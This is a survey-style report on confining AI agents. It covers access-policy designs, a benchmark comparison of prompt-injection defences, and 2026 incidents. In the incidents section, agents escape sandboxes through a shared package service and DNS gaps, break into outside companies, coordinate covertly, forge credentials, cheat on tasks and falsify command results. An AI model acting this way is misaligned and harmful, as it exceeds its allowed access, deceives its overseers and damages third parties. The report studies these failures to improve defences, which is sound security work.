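Nobody can trace data through a language model, so the policy must treat any agent that can both read the file and use the network as if it will leak the file. A fixed policy must therefore deny one of those permissions from the start, even to an agent that never opens the file. The temporal rule lets the agent keep network access until it reads the file.

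The rest of the policy language expresses limits that do not change. A rule can select files by an attribute such as their path:

Path(*e*) ∈ /secure/* ⇒ P(*e*, Agent) = ∅

This gives the agent no permissions for anything in that directory. The language has an Append permission that suits logs, because an agent with Append but not Write can add entries but cannot overwrite earlier ones.

Taken literally, the temporal rule would disable most current agents. If the model runs on another company's servers, the agent's program has to send the file's contents there, which the rule forbids once the agent has read the file. The operator would have to run the model locally or exempt the connection to the model's provider. KAIROS exempts it by treating the provider as part of the agent.

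Cloudflare's version is more selective. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, argues that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter, whereas he would give the agent less power so that there is less to judge. He contrasts this with Google's *Beyond Zero*, which puts a reasoning engine behind each decision, and considers the two compatible. In his model, the operator writes a template for each type of task. When a task starts, the system computes its ceiling:

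ceiling = template ∩ authority of the person or system that starts it ∩ authority of the agent service

It then removes whatever the owners of the resources forbid. The agent can ask for less than the ceiling but never for more.

During the task, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can only reduce the agent's remaining access. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. At first, the agent is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. When it requests the report, the system holds back the response until the route to the processor and its support desk is closed and every enforcement point has confirmed the change. The agent later reads a ledger entry containing an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, but it can no longer reach the support desk.

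Closing the route before the data arrives prevents an agent from reading a secret and sending it before the rule takes effect. The summary can still go out because its fixed format allows only totals and a status, with no free text. For the repair agent, a similar policy could close access to package registries once it has read a customer's data, and leave open the push to its one branch. However, the data could still leave in that push because it carries free text. Silverlock acknowledges that his model cannot prevent leaks through an approved destination that an attacker controls, or through an output format that is too broad. The model is a reference architecture, and he reports no tests of it.

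### Boundaries built from declared intent

A more radical proposal gives the agent no general-purpose operations to restrict. In *AgenticOS*, a Tencent design unrelated to the workshop of that name, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that users authorize tasks, while operating systems grant files, sockets and processes. Each is neutral on its own, but a hijacked agent can combine them to do almost anything. The researchers want the system to check whether an effect fits the declared task.

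In AgenticOS, the agent submits a structured declaration called a Manifest before it starts. The Manifest lists the task's inputs, outputs, permitted web domains and methods, tools, and the points where a person must confirm. A builder program then creates an environment that contains only the matching operations, such as `RunUnitTest`, `ApplyPatch` or `FetchJSON`. If the Manifest does not mention the network, the environment contains no function for network access. The ordinary system calls `open`, `socket`, `execve` and `fork` are permanently absent.

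Omitting a function makes it harder to misuse than forbidding it does, and the operations that remain have clear meanings that a guard can check. The design would suit an agent with a small, stable set of duties. The repair agent is a harder case because it needs compilers, package managers and other existing programs, which Zhao and colleagues concede cannot run unmodified in this environment. `RunUnitTest` also has to execute whatever code the agent has just written, so the system still has to run general computation on its side of the boundary and needs a sandbox there.

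AgenticOS can enforce only part of a user's intent. It compares each operation with a list of domains, paths and methods, which amounts to a fixed limit for one task. Deciding whether that list matches what the user wanted still requires judgment. An agent might declare "data analysis" and include code that searches for passwords, and Zhao and colleagues note that no analysis can detect every such mismatch, because predicting what arbitrary code will do is undecidable. Permitted operations can also cause harm in combination. For example, an agent could fetch confidential data, have a model summarize it, and upload the summary. Zhao and colleagues propose labeling data, analyzing such chains, and requiring human confirmation for risky effects. AgenticOS is a conceptual architecture, so there is no evidence yet that any of this works.

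Another approach keeps ordinary applications and prepares rules for different intentions in advance. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, index each rule by the function and the user's purpose. If a user asks an agent to delete a named file, the rule checks the path. If the user asks for a general clean-up, it checks that a backup exists. Developers can review both rules before anyone runs the agent. At run time, a language model must still infer the user's purpose from the request, so part of the decision depends on the model's judgment. The system also relies on the agent's program to request a check before each action, and a hostile script in a shell would not request one.

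### Human review at Microsoft

Microsoft's current rule for Azure SRE Agent lets the agent read without asking, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks all deletions. Mehta and Agarwal consider this safe but crude, because it treats restarting one test machine like a change to a critical service. In their view, a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". Microsoft also documents an Autonomous mode, which it recommends only after the operator has gained confidence in how the agent handles a type of incident.

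Mehta and Agarwal are building a guard outside the agent that would assess the operation, its target, and the evidence for it. Low-risk actions with current evidence would proceed, while actions on critical targets or with weak evidence would wait for a person. They call this the least settled part of their design and give no figures for its accuracy.

One of their incidents shows why they want to include evidence. An agent had instructions to perform five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which stops it and releases its hardware. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent remembered a similar case in which deallocation had been safe and went ahead. A simple program outside the agent could have prevented this by refusing to deallocate any machine without five recent successful checks. That rule is a safety property in Schneider's sense. The agent also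 acted through a path that the approval policy did not cover, so the first repair is to close that path.

Fixed limits would have helped with some other incidents too. In one, the agent had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet. An egress rule that blocks unlisted hosts prevents this without anyone assessing the agent's reasons. In another, the agent found a customer's password in a repository, quoted it in a report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. No simple boundary covers this, because the agent had good reason to read the repository, and a password there looks like any other text. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it, but it can remove only the secrets it recognises.

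If a person has to approve an action, the request should describe one exact effect. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, another set of lecture slides, sorts effects by their consequences and by how easily someone can undo them. Reading a file or editing a private copy proceeds automatically, sending an email or deploying software needs approval, and destroying data needs two people or an emergency procedure. In its sample code, an approval contains a hash of the proposed action, expires after 15 minutes and works once. The program checks the relevant conditions again just before acting. If Dana approved merging one commit and the repair agent then added another, the hash would no longer match and she would have to review the change again.

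Narasimha cites Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which helps identify where a person is needed. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three things: exposure to text from outsiders, access to private data or powerful operations, and a way to send messages out or alter other systems. The repair agent has all three by design, because it reads strangers' tickets, works on private code and pushes changes, so a person must read its branch before it is merged.

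People are bad at reviewing a long stream of harmless requests. Silverlock points to Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that users learned to click without reading. He reserves human decisions for writing task templates and for risky actions already within the ceiling. Nobody can restore a permission that the Trust Ratchet has removed from a running task. If the work needs that permission, someone has to authorize a new task in a fresh environment. This is inconvenient, but it stops a hijacked agent from persuading a tired engineer to restore the permission.

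### Fixed lists as judgments

Someone could object that every fixed list of limits depends on a judgment about context. Narasimha's rule that agents may not scale a service to zero suits production, but a company may want its test systems to shut down every night. A ban on deleting repositories suits the repair agent but would make a clean-up agent useless. Even a ban on root access would be wrong for an agent that configures new machines.

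The objection is right that no list is free of context, and a limit can be hard for one agent and soft for another. But security depends on who makes that judgment and when. Someone who writes a limit in advance has not been reading the attacker's ticket, and can test the limit and ask colleagues to review it. A model that decides during the task has more information about the work, but some of that information comes from the attacker.

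Decisions made in advance are also more consistent. Gong and colleagues had language models generate a policy for the same function several times, with the models' randomness set to zero. The policies' average similarity was only 0.76, where 1 means identical. Similarity was 0.91 for structure but only 0.60 for meaning. An operator who relied on such policies could find the same action permitted one day and refused the next.

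A further reason for "no root" is that an agent with root can switch off its other limits. This reason applies even if repairs often need root. An agent that configures new machines can have root on them, as long as something outside those machines enforces the agent's own limits.

Fixed lists still go wrong, so operators need a way to correct them. Silverlock proposes a system that compares each template with records of what agents did under it. If many successful runs never used a permission, the system suggests removing it. If tasks repeatedly fail when a particular request is refused, the system suggests allowing it, provided the task's definition and the resource's owner support the request. A person decides whether to accept each suggestion. Silverlock warns that repeated refusals alone prove little, since an attacker can keep trying a forbidden action until it looks routine. He also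 warns that an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. Approved changes apply only to later tasks, so the agent whose behaviour prompted a change cannot use it in the same run.

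## What have tests and incidents shown?

Few of the designs described so far come with attack tests. The KAIROS tests are among the most detailed, but they measure only how well its monitor chooses which of an agent's actions to release, not whether the isolation around the agent holds. Some evidence on isolation comes from incidents in 2026 in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems.

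### The KAIROS tests

Hempel and colleagues used AgentDojo as their main benchmark. It simulates banking, Slack, travel and office applications, and contains 97 tasks for an agent to do on a user's behalf. It also has 629 attack cases, which plant an attacker's instruction in something the agent reads during one of those tasks. The researchers measured attack success, the share of attack cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and the share of ordinary tasks it completed when there was no attack. They combined the two in a score called net resilient performance:

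score = tasks completed × (1 − attack success)

They compared KAIROS with five other defences:

- Spotlighting marks outside text as data in the agent's prompt.
- Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after the outside text.
- A detector, which is a separate trained model, looks for injected instructions in tool results.
- Progent has a language model derive a policy from the user's task, then enforces that policy on the agent's tool calls.
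- CaMeL turns the user's task into a program and runs it under rules about where data may go.

The first agent model was GPT-4.1, which also acted as KAIROS's decision oracle and wrote Progent's policies. Hempel and colleagues then repeated the tests with two models whose weights are public. The results, in percent, were:

| Defence | GPT-4.1: attacks | GPT-4.1: tasks | Qwen3.6-35B: attacks | Qwen3.6-35B: tasks | Llama-3.3-70B: attacks | Llama-3.3-70B: tasks |
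|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 82.7 | 28.3 | 87.0 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| Spotlighting | 49.2 | 81.7 | 30.8 | 83.8 | 28.7 | 38.0 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 44.6 | 87.6 | 14.4 | 86.3 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| Detector | 9.5 | 40.1 | 2.9 | 50.5 | 4.0 | 20.1 |
| Progent | 11.5 | 78.2 | 5.4 | 82.1 | 8.0 | 31.8 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 | 38.0 | 0.4 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 26.5 |
| KAIROS | 2.7 | 85.1 | 1.3 | 84.6 | 2.4 | 32.3 |

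With GPT-4.1, KAIROS cut the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. The agent completed 85.1 percent of ordinary tasks with KAIROS and 82.7 percent without it, but this difference is only two or three tasks, so it doesn't show that KAIROS improves ordinary work. Under attack, however, the share of user tasks completed rose from 59.8 to 69.5 percent. An undefended agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task, whereas an agent defended by KAIROS receives a message that the action was refused and that the rest of the task still stands.

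The two prompt-based defences did little to protect GPT-4.1. Sandwiching halved attack success for Qwen, but spotlighting gave both models slightly worse results than no defence.

CaMeL let through the fewest attacks but completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. With GPT-4.1 it scored 37.9, against 69.2 for Progent and 82.8 for KAIROS. The score weights security and usefulness equally, which will not suit every operator. An agent that completed every task but let through one attack in ten would score 90, while one that blocked every attack but completed 89 percent of tasks would score 89. A company whose agent moves money might well prefer the second, and might prefer CaMeL to KAIROS for the same reason. The tests also had no person to approve blocked actions, which put designs such as Progent at a disadvantage because they would normally ask for approval.

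An operator's risk also depends heavily on what the agent does, which the average of 2.7 percent doesn't show. With GPT-4.1, no attack got past KAIROS in the banking and office suites, but 7.9 percent did in the travel suite.

### Refusing every doubtful action

Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version of KAIROS, which refuses every action the policy would otherwise defer. They report that its attack success rate differed from the full version's by no more than the variation between runs. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.1 to 42.7 percent, and the share completed under attack fell from 69.5 to 34.7 percent.

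The policy therefore seems to provide most of the security, while deferral and the oracle restore the agent's usefulness. The policy released 83 percent of actions in ordinary runs and 72 percent under attack without consulting the oracle. The oracle refused only one of the actions it received in ordinary runs, but more than half of those it received under attack.

These figures partly support separating hard boundaries from soft permissions. A rule that refuses any action whose destination or command doesn't come from a trusted source is easy to enforce, but in these tests it stopped about half of the work the agent could otherwise do. A few hard boundaries, such as a ban on deleting repositories, would block far less work because ordinary tasks rarely need the forbidden actions.

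In another experiment on the banking suite, Hempel and colleagues varied the model sizes, pairing agents and oracles from the Qwen3.5 family with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters. They concluded that a mid-sized oracle is sufficient. The smallest oracle lowered the score by 10.7 to 12.5 points for two of the agents but gave the third its best result. The shares of ordinary tasks completed are all multiples of one sixteenth, so a single task probably accounts for more than six points. Most of these differences therefore amount to one or two tasks, too few to establish how strong an oracle has to be.

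### Open-ended tasks and an adaptive attacker

AgentDyn has 560 attack cases and 60 open-ended tasks, in which the agent works out what to do as it goes. With GPT-4o as the agent, 1.7 percent of attacks succeeded against the agent defended by KAIROS, compared with 37.8 percent against the undefended agent. The agent completed 51.7 percent of ordinary tasks with KAIROS and 53.3 percent without it, a difference of about one task.

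Under attack, the agent completed 37.1 percent of user tasks with KAIROS, compared with 55.5 percent with no defense. Later steps may need the real result of an action that KAIROS is holding. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90 percent of their utility, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62 percent. The problem grows in long sessions because each release covers only one action, so KAIROS holds the next action that uses the same untrusted value too.

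Progent matched KAIROS's attack success on AgentDyn but completed only 5.8 percent of user tasks under attack. Hempel and colleagues left out CaMeL because it fixes its program before the task begins. They took the AgentDyn figures for the other defences from the benchmark's own publication instead of rerunning the tests, so this comparison is less reliable than the one on AgentDojo.

AutoDojo tests defences against an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrites each of 389 injections over six rounds to get past the defence. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 52.4 percent of the time without a defence, 8.8 percent with KAIROS and 7.7 percent with Progent. The agent completed 65.3 percent of ordinary tasks with KAIROS and 63.2 percent with Progent, so neither defence was clearly better. The attacks that still beat KAIROS were in tasks where the user tells the agent to follow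 a document's instructions.

The real risk could be higher than 8.8 percent. AutoDojo's attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, while the attacker in KAIROS's threat model also knows the policy and the oracle. Hempel and colleagues therefore call their result a lower bound.

### Overhead

Hempel and colleagues measured the delay from the isolation itself by creating, writing, saving, reading and deleting small files in the virtual machine. The monitor added 9.62 milliseconds to each cycle of these five operations, or about 1.9 milliseconds per operation. The proxy added about 1.2 milliseconds to each permitted web request.

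They describe these delays as negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. That is fair for an agent that edits a few files between replies, but a build with 100,000 such operations in the working directory would take about three minutes longer. The test forced each file onto the disk, which builds seldom do, so an operator should time a real build before relying on this estimate.

The oracle also increased the amount of text KAIROS processed, measured in tokens, by 17.7 percent in ordinary runs and 33.6 percent under attack. CaMeL's developers report that it uses about 2.8 times the input and 2.7 times the output of an ordinary agent.

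### Limits of the KAIROS tests

The three benchmarks simulate tools as objects in a program's memory, so the security tests did not use KAIROS's virtual machine, its temporary file layer or its proxy. An adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event and passed it to the monitor. The results are evidence about the monitor's decisions, but they cannot show whether hostile code could escape from the virtual machine or find a connection that avoids the proxy. The prototype also keeps the agent's own credentials inside the virtual machine, so the tests do not evaluate designs that keep credentials outside it.

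The adapter also gave the monitor better information than it would have in practice. For each tool, the policy stated whether its effects were reversible and which argument named the destination. At a real boundary, the monitor receives only file operations and web requests. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can express fewer rules in those terms and must leave the rest to the oracle. The policy might therefore decide fewer than 83 percent of ordinary actions by itself. None of the benchmarks includes an attack whose individual steps are all legitimate.

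Each configuration ran only once, so small differences, including the one between the strict and full versions, are hard to interpret. The agent models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. A newer model might follow fewer injections, but it might also be better at disguising what it sends when it does follow one.

### Designs without attack tests

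Most of the other designs have less evidence behind them. The published descriptions of Grimlock, ClawLess, AgenticOS and Cloudflare's Agent Access Model include no measurements. Red Hat demonstrated its token exchange but reported no attack tests. The measurements of TLSLatch and TEE Anchor cover delay, which doesn't show how well a system resists attack. The formal analyses by Sardar and others come closest to an independent test of attested connections, and they found flaws that led to fixes in real products. But they examined protocols between machines, not a complete channel between two agents and their guards. None of the published evaluations of these designs describes an outside team attacking the interception hooks that force an agent's traffic through a guard.

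Narasimha evaluates his Kubernetes framework by argument. He matches each of ten types of threat to at least two layers of protection and works through four hypothetical attacks. In one, an attacker uses a log entry to tell any agent that reads it to scale an online shop's checkout to zero. Narasimha concludes that the attacker would have to defeat three independent checks: the separation between the agent that reads logs and the one that plans actions, the gateway's policy, and the rule at the cluster's central server.

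This is a sensible way to find gaps, but it assumes that the checks are independent and correctly configured. Narasimha notes that the consistency of so many policies also needs testing. He proposes a version of AgentDojo for Kubernetes but leaves the experiments to future work.

### The Hugging Face attack

In 2026, agents tested several real boundaries in unplanned incidents. The repair each incident calls for depends on whether the boundary was absent, misconfigured, incomplete, or working as designed but too permissive.

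In July, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, agents escaped sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to agents looking for ways to cheat on their assigned tasks.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI to prepare the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack.

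The boundary stopped the sandboxes from contacting the internet directly, but it let them use a shared service that supplied software packages and had internet access. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, then used it to reach the internet and communicate with each other. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. After an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service on 8 July, and agents regained internet access the same day.

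The package service was a potential confused deputy, because it could send requests to the internet for agents that were not allowed to send their own. That made it part of the security mechanism under Anderson's first requirement. A large general-purpose program that takes complicated input from hostile code is poorly suited to that role.

Several measures described earlier would have applied. A guard between the service and the internet could have limited it to downloads from listed package sources, even after agents had taken over the service. Giving each sandbox a separate, read-only copy of the packages would have removed the shared space where the agents wrote messages. OpenAI says its new controls are meant to prevent a single compromised workload or supporting service from providing unauthorized internet access. Nobody has shown that these measures would have been enough. The agents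 kept finding new flaws and might have found one in the guard.

Tokens and attestation would have helped less. The agents used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed on the internet. They could not have used tokens bound to their owners' connections, but they also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's servers, which narrow tokens do not fix. At OpenAI, they obtained the package service's signing key and created administrator credentials, which short token lifetimes do not prevent. OpenAI does not mention attestation in its post. Attestation can detect altered software when it starts, but the agents took over a genuine service while it was running.

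On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machine environments. An agent with that access may be able to change the isolation boundary. OpenAI does not say in the post whether any agent did so.

OpenAI had not applied some of its usual safeguards to these evaluations. It later found that its production ChatGPT program and instructions can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent set up the July message board. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor with knowledge of the incident.

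### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an outside company's test environment. The models then gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. According to Valverde's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (2026), Anthropic blamed a configuration error caused by a misunderstanding with its testing partner, and did not think the models had deliberately tried to escape.

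This boundary was misconfigured, and these runs had no effective barrier to the internet. The most suitable measure is an egress rule on the host that drops all traffic unless someone explicitly permits it. An automatic test before each run would also help, in which a program inside the sandbox tries to reach several outside addresses and the evaluation starts only if every attempt fails. This test doesn't depend on two companies understanding a setting the same way.

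Attestation could help when one company relies on another's boundary. The partner's guard could send signed evidence of its current network rules, and Anthropic's systems could refuse to start a run if the rules allowed internet access. This would catch a rule that differed from the agreed one, but would not help if the two companies had agreed on the wrong rule.

*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved responded differently to evidence that the targets were real. An operator therefore cannot count on every model to notice a missing boundary and stop.

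Reviewing records afterwards is a poor substitute for testing beforehand. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were affected. A random check of 1,000 of those runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six.

### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. The agent got through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet names, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

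This boundary was also incomplete. The web proxy blocked the agent's direct request to the chatbot, but name lookups could still reach the public internet. The no-bypass condition on name lookups covers this case. Narasimha's sample policy could leave a similar gap.

OpenAI has since limited lookups to a short list of domains and record types, as Mediafax reports in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. It has also added blocking at two independent layers, either of which should prevent the same access on its own. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the repair and ran further attack tests.

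The monitor detected the agent's access after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the review began. The agent could therefore have had access for nearly three hours. A working automatic stop could have shortened that by more than two hours, while faster detection would have shortened it by at most 18 minutes.

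OpenAI's safety case relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second only partly true, because a later review found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and the monitoring had not assigned all of them the expected severity. Some reviews had counted an attempt as a failure because the agent did not get the information it wanted, even though its request had left the sandbox. A boundary test should record whether anything got out, even if the agent gained nothing. According to OpenAI, the training process was already penalising this behaviour correctly, and the agent did it anyway.

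### Boundaries that were too wide

Agents sometimes misuse access that the operator has allowed. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents had internet access while they worked on a simulated network. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on outside systems, one of which involved a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. AISI said a possible cause was that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

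Clearer instructions might have helped, but only if the model followed them. If the exercise needed only a few outside sites, the operator could have listed them and had a guard block the rest. If it needed the open web, the guard could at least have blocked requests that create accounts or carry credentials from inside the sandbox. The exposed token could also have been useless to the agent that found it if it had already expired or been bound to its intended holder.

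The same difficulty arises with ordinary research tasks. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian health services portal and opened some private files, according to Mediafax. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident 54 days later, on 11 August.

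An agent that needs to search the web cannot be limited to a short list of hosts. A guard could let it fetch public pages but hold any request that logs in or changes something. The agent could still fetch a private file if a badly protected site serves it to anyone who requests its URL. The site's owner has to protect that file, because the guard may be unable to distinguish the request from an ordinary page view.

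### Injection tests and incidents without an attacker

The AgentDojo, AgentDyn and AutoDojo benchmarks test whether an agent follows instructions planted by an outsider. In the incidents above, by contrast, agents working on tasks from their own operators went beyond what those operators had allowed. The Cline case from early 2026 is closer to the benchmarks, because an attacker could steer the agent with a crafted issue title.

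KAIROS's 2.7 percent attack success rate depends on the agent not disguising the values it sends, and agents in the Hugging Face incident used deception. Greenblatt reports that agents had deliberately falsified command results in more than 7 percent of the transcripts in the investigators' data. The examples the investigators found were easy-to-notice tests, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Even so, an operator should not assume that a capable agent will leave the values it sends recognisable.

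Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The incidents are consistent with that view, since OpenAI's agents defeated a sandbox that OpenAI had tested, but they do not establish it, because each boundary also lacked a measure that designers already knew about. METR's investigation cannot settle the question either, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the planned repairs from the investigation.

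There is also no reliable failure rate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. There is no total to divide that count by, and a boundary that works usually leaves only a log entry. Incidents come to light mainly when somebody looks for them, and Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review.

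METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. To judge a security boundary, the investigators would also need the network rules in force at the time and records of what left the sandbox.
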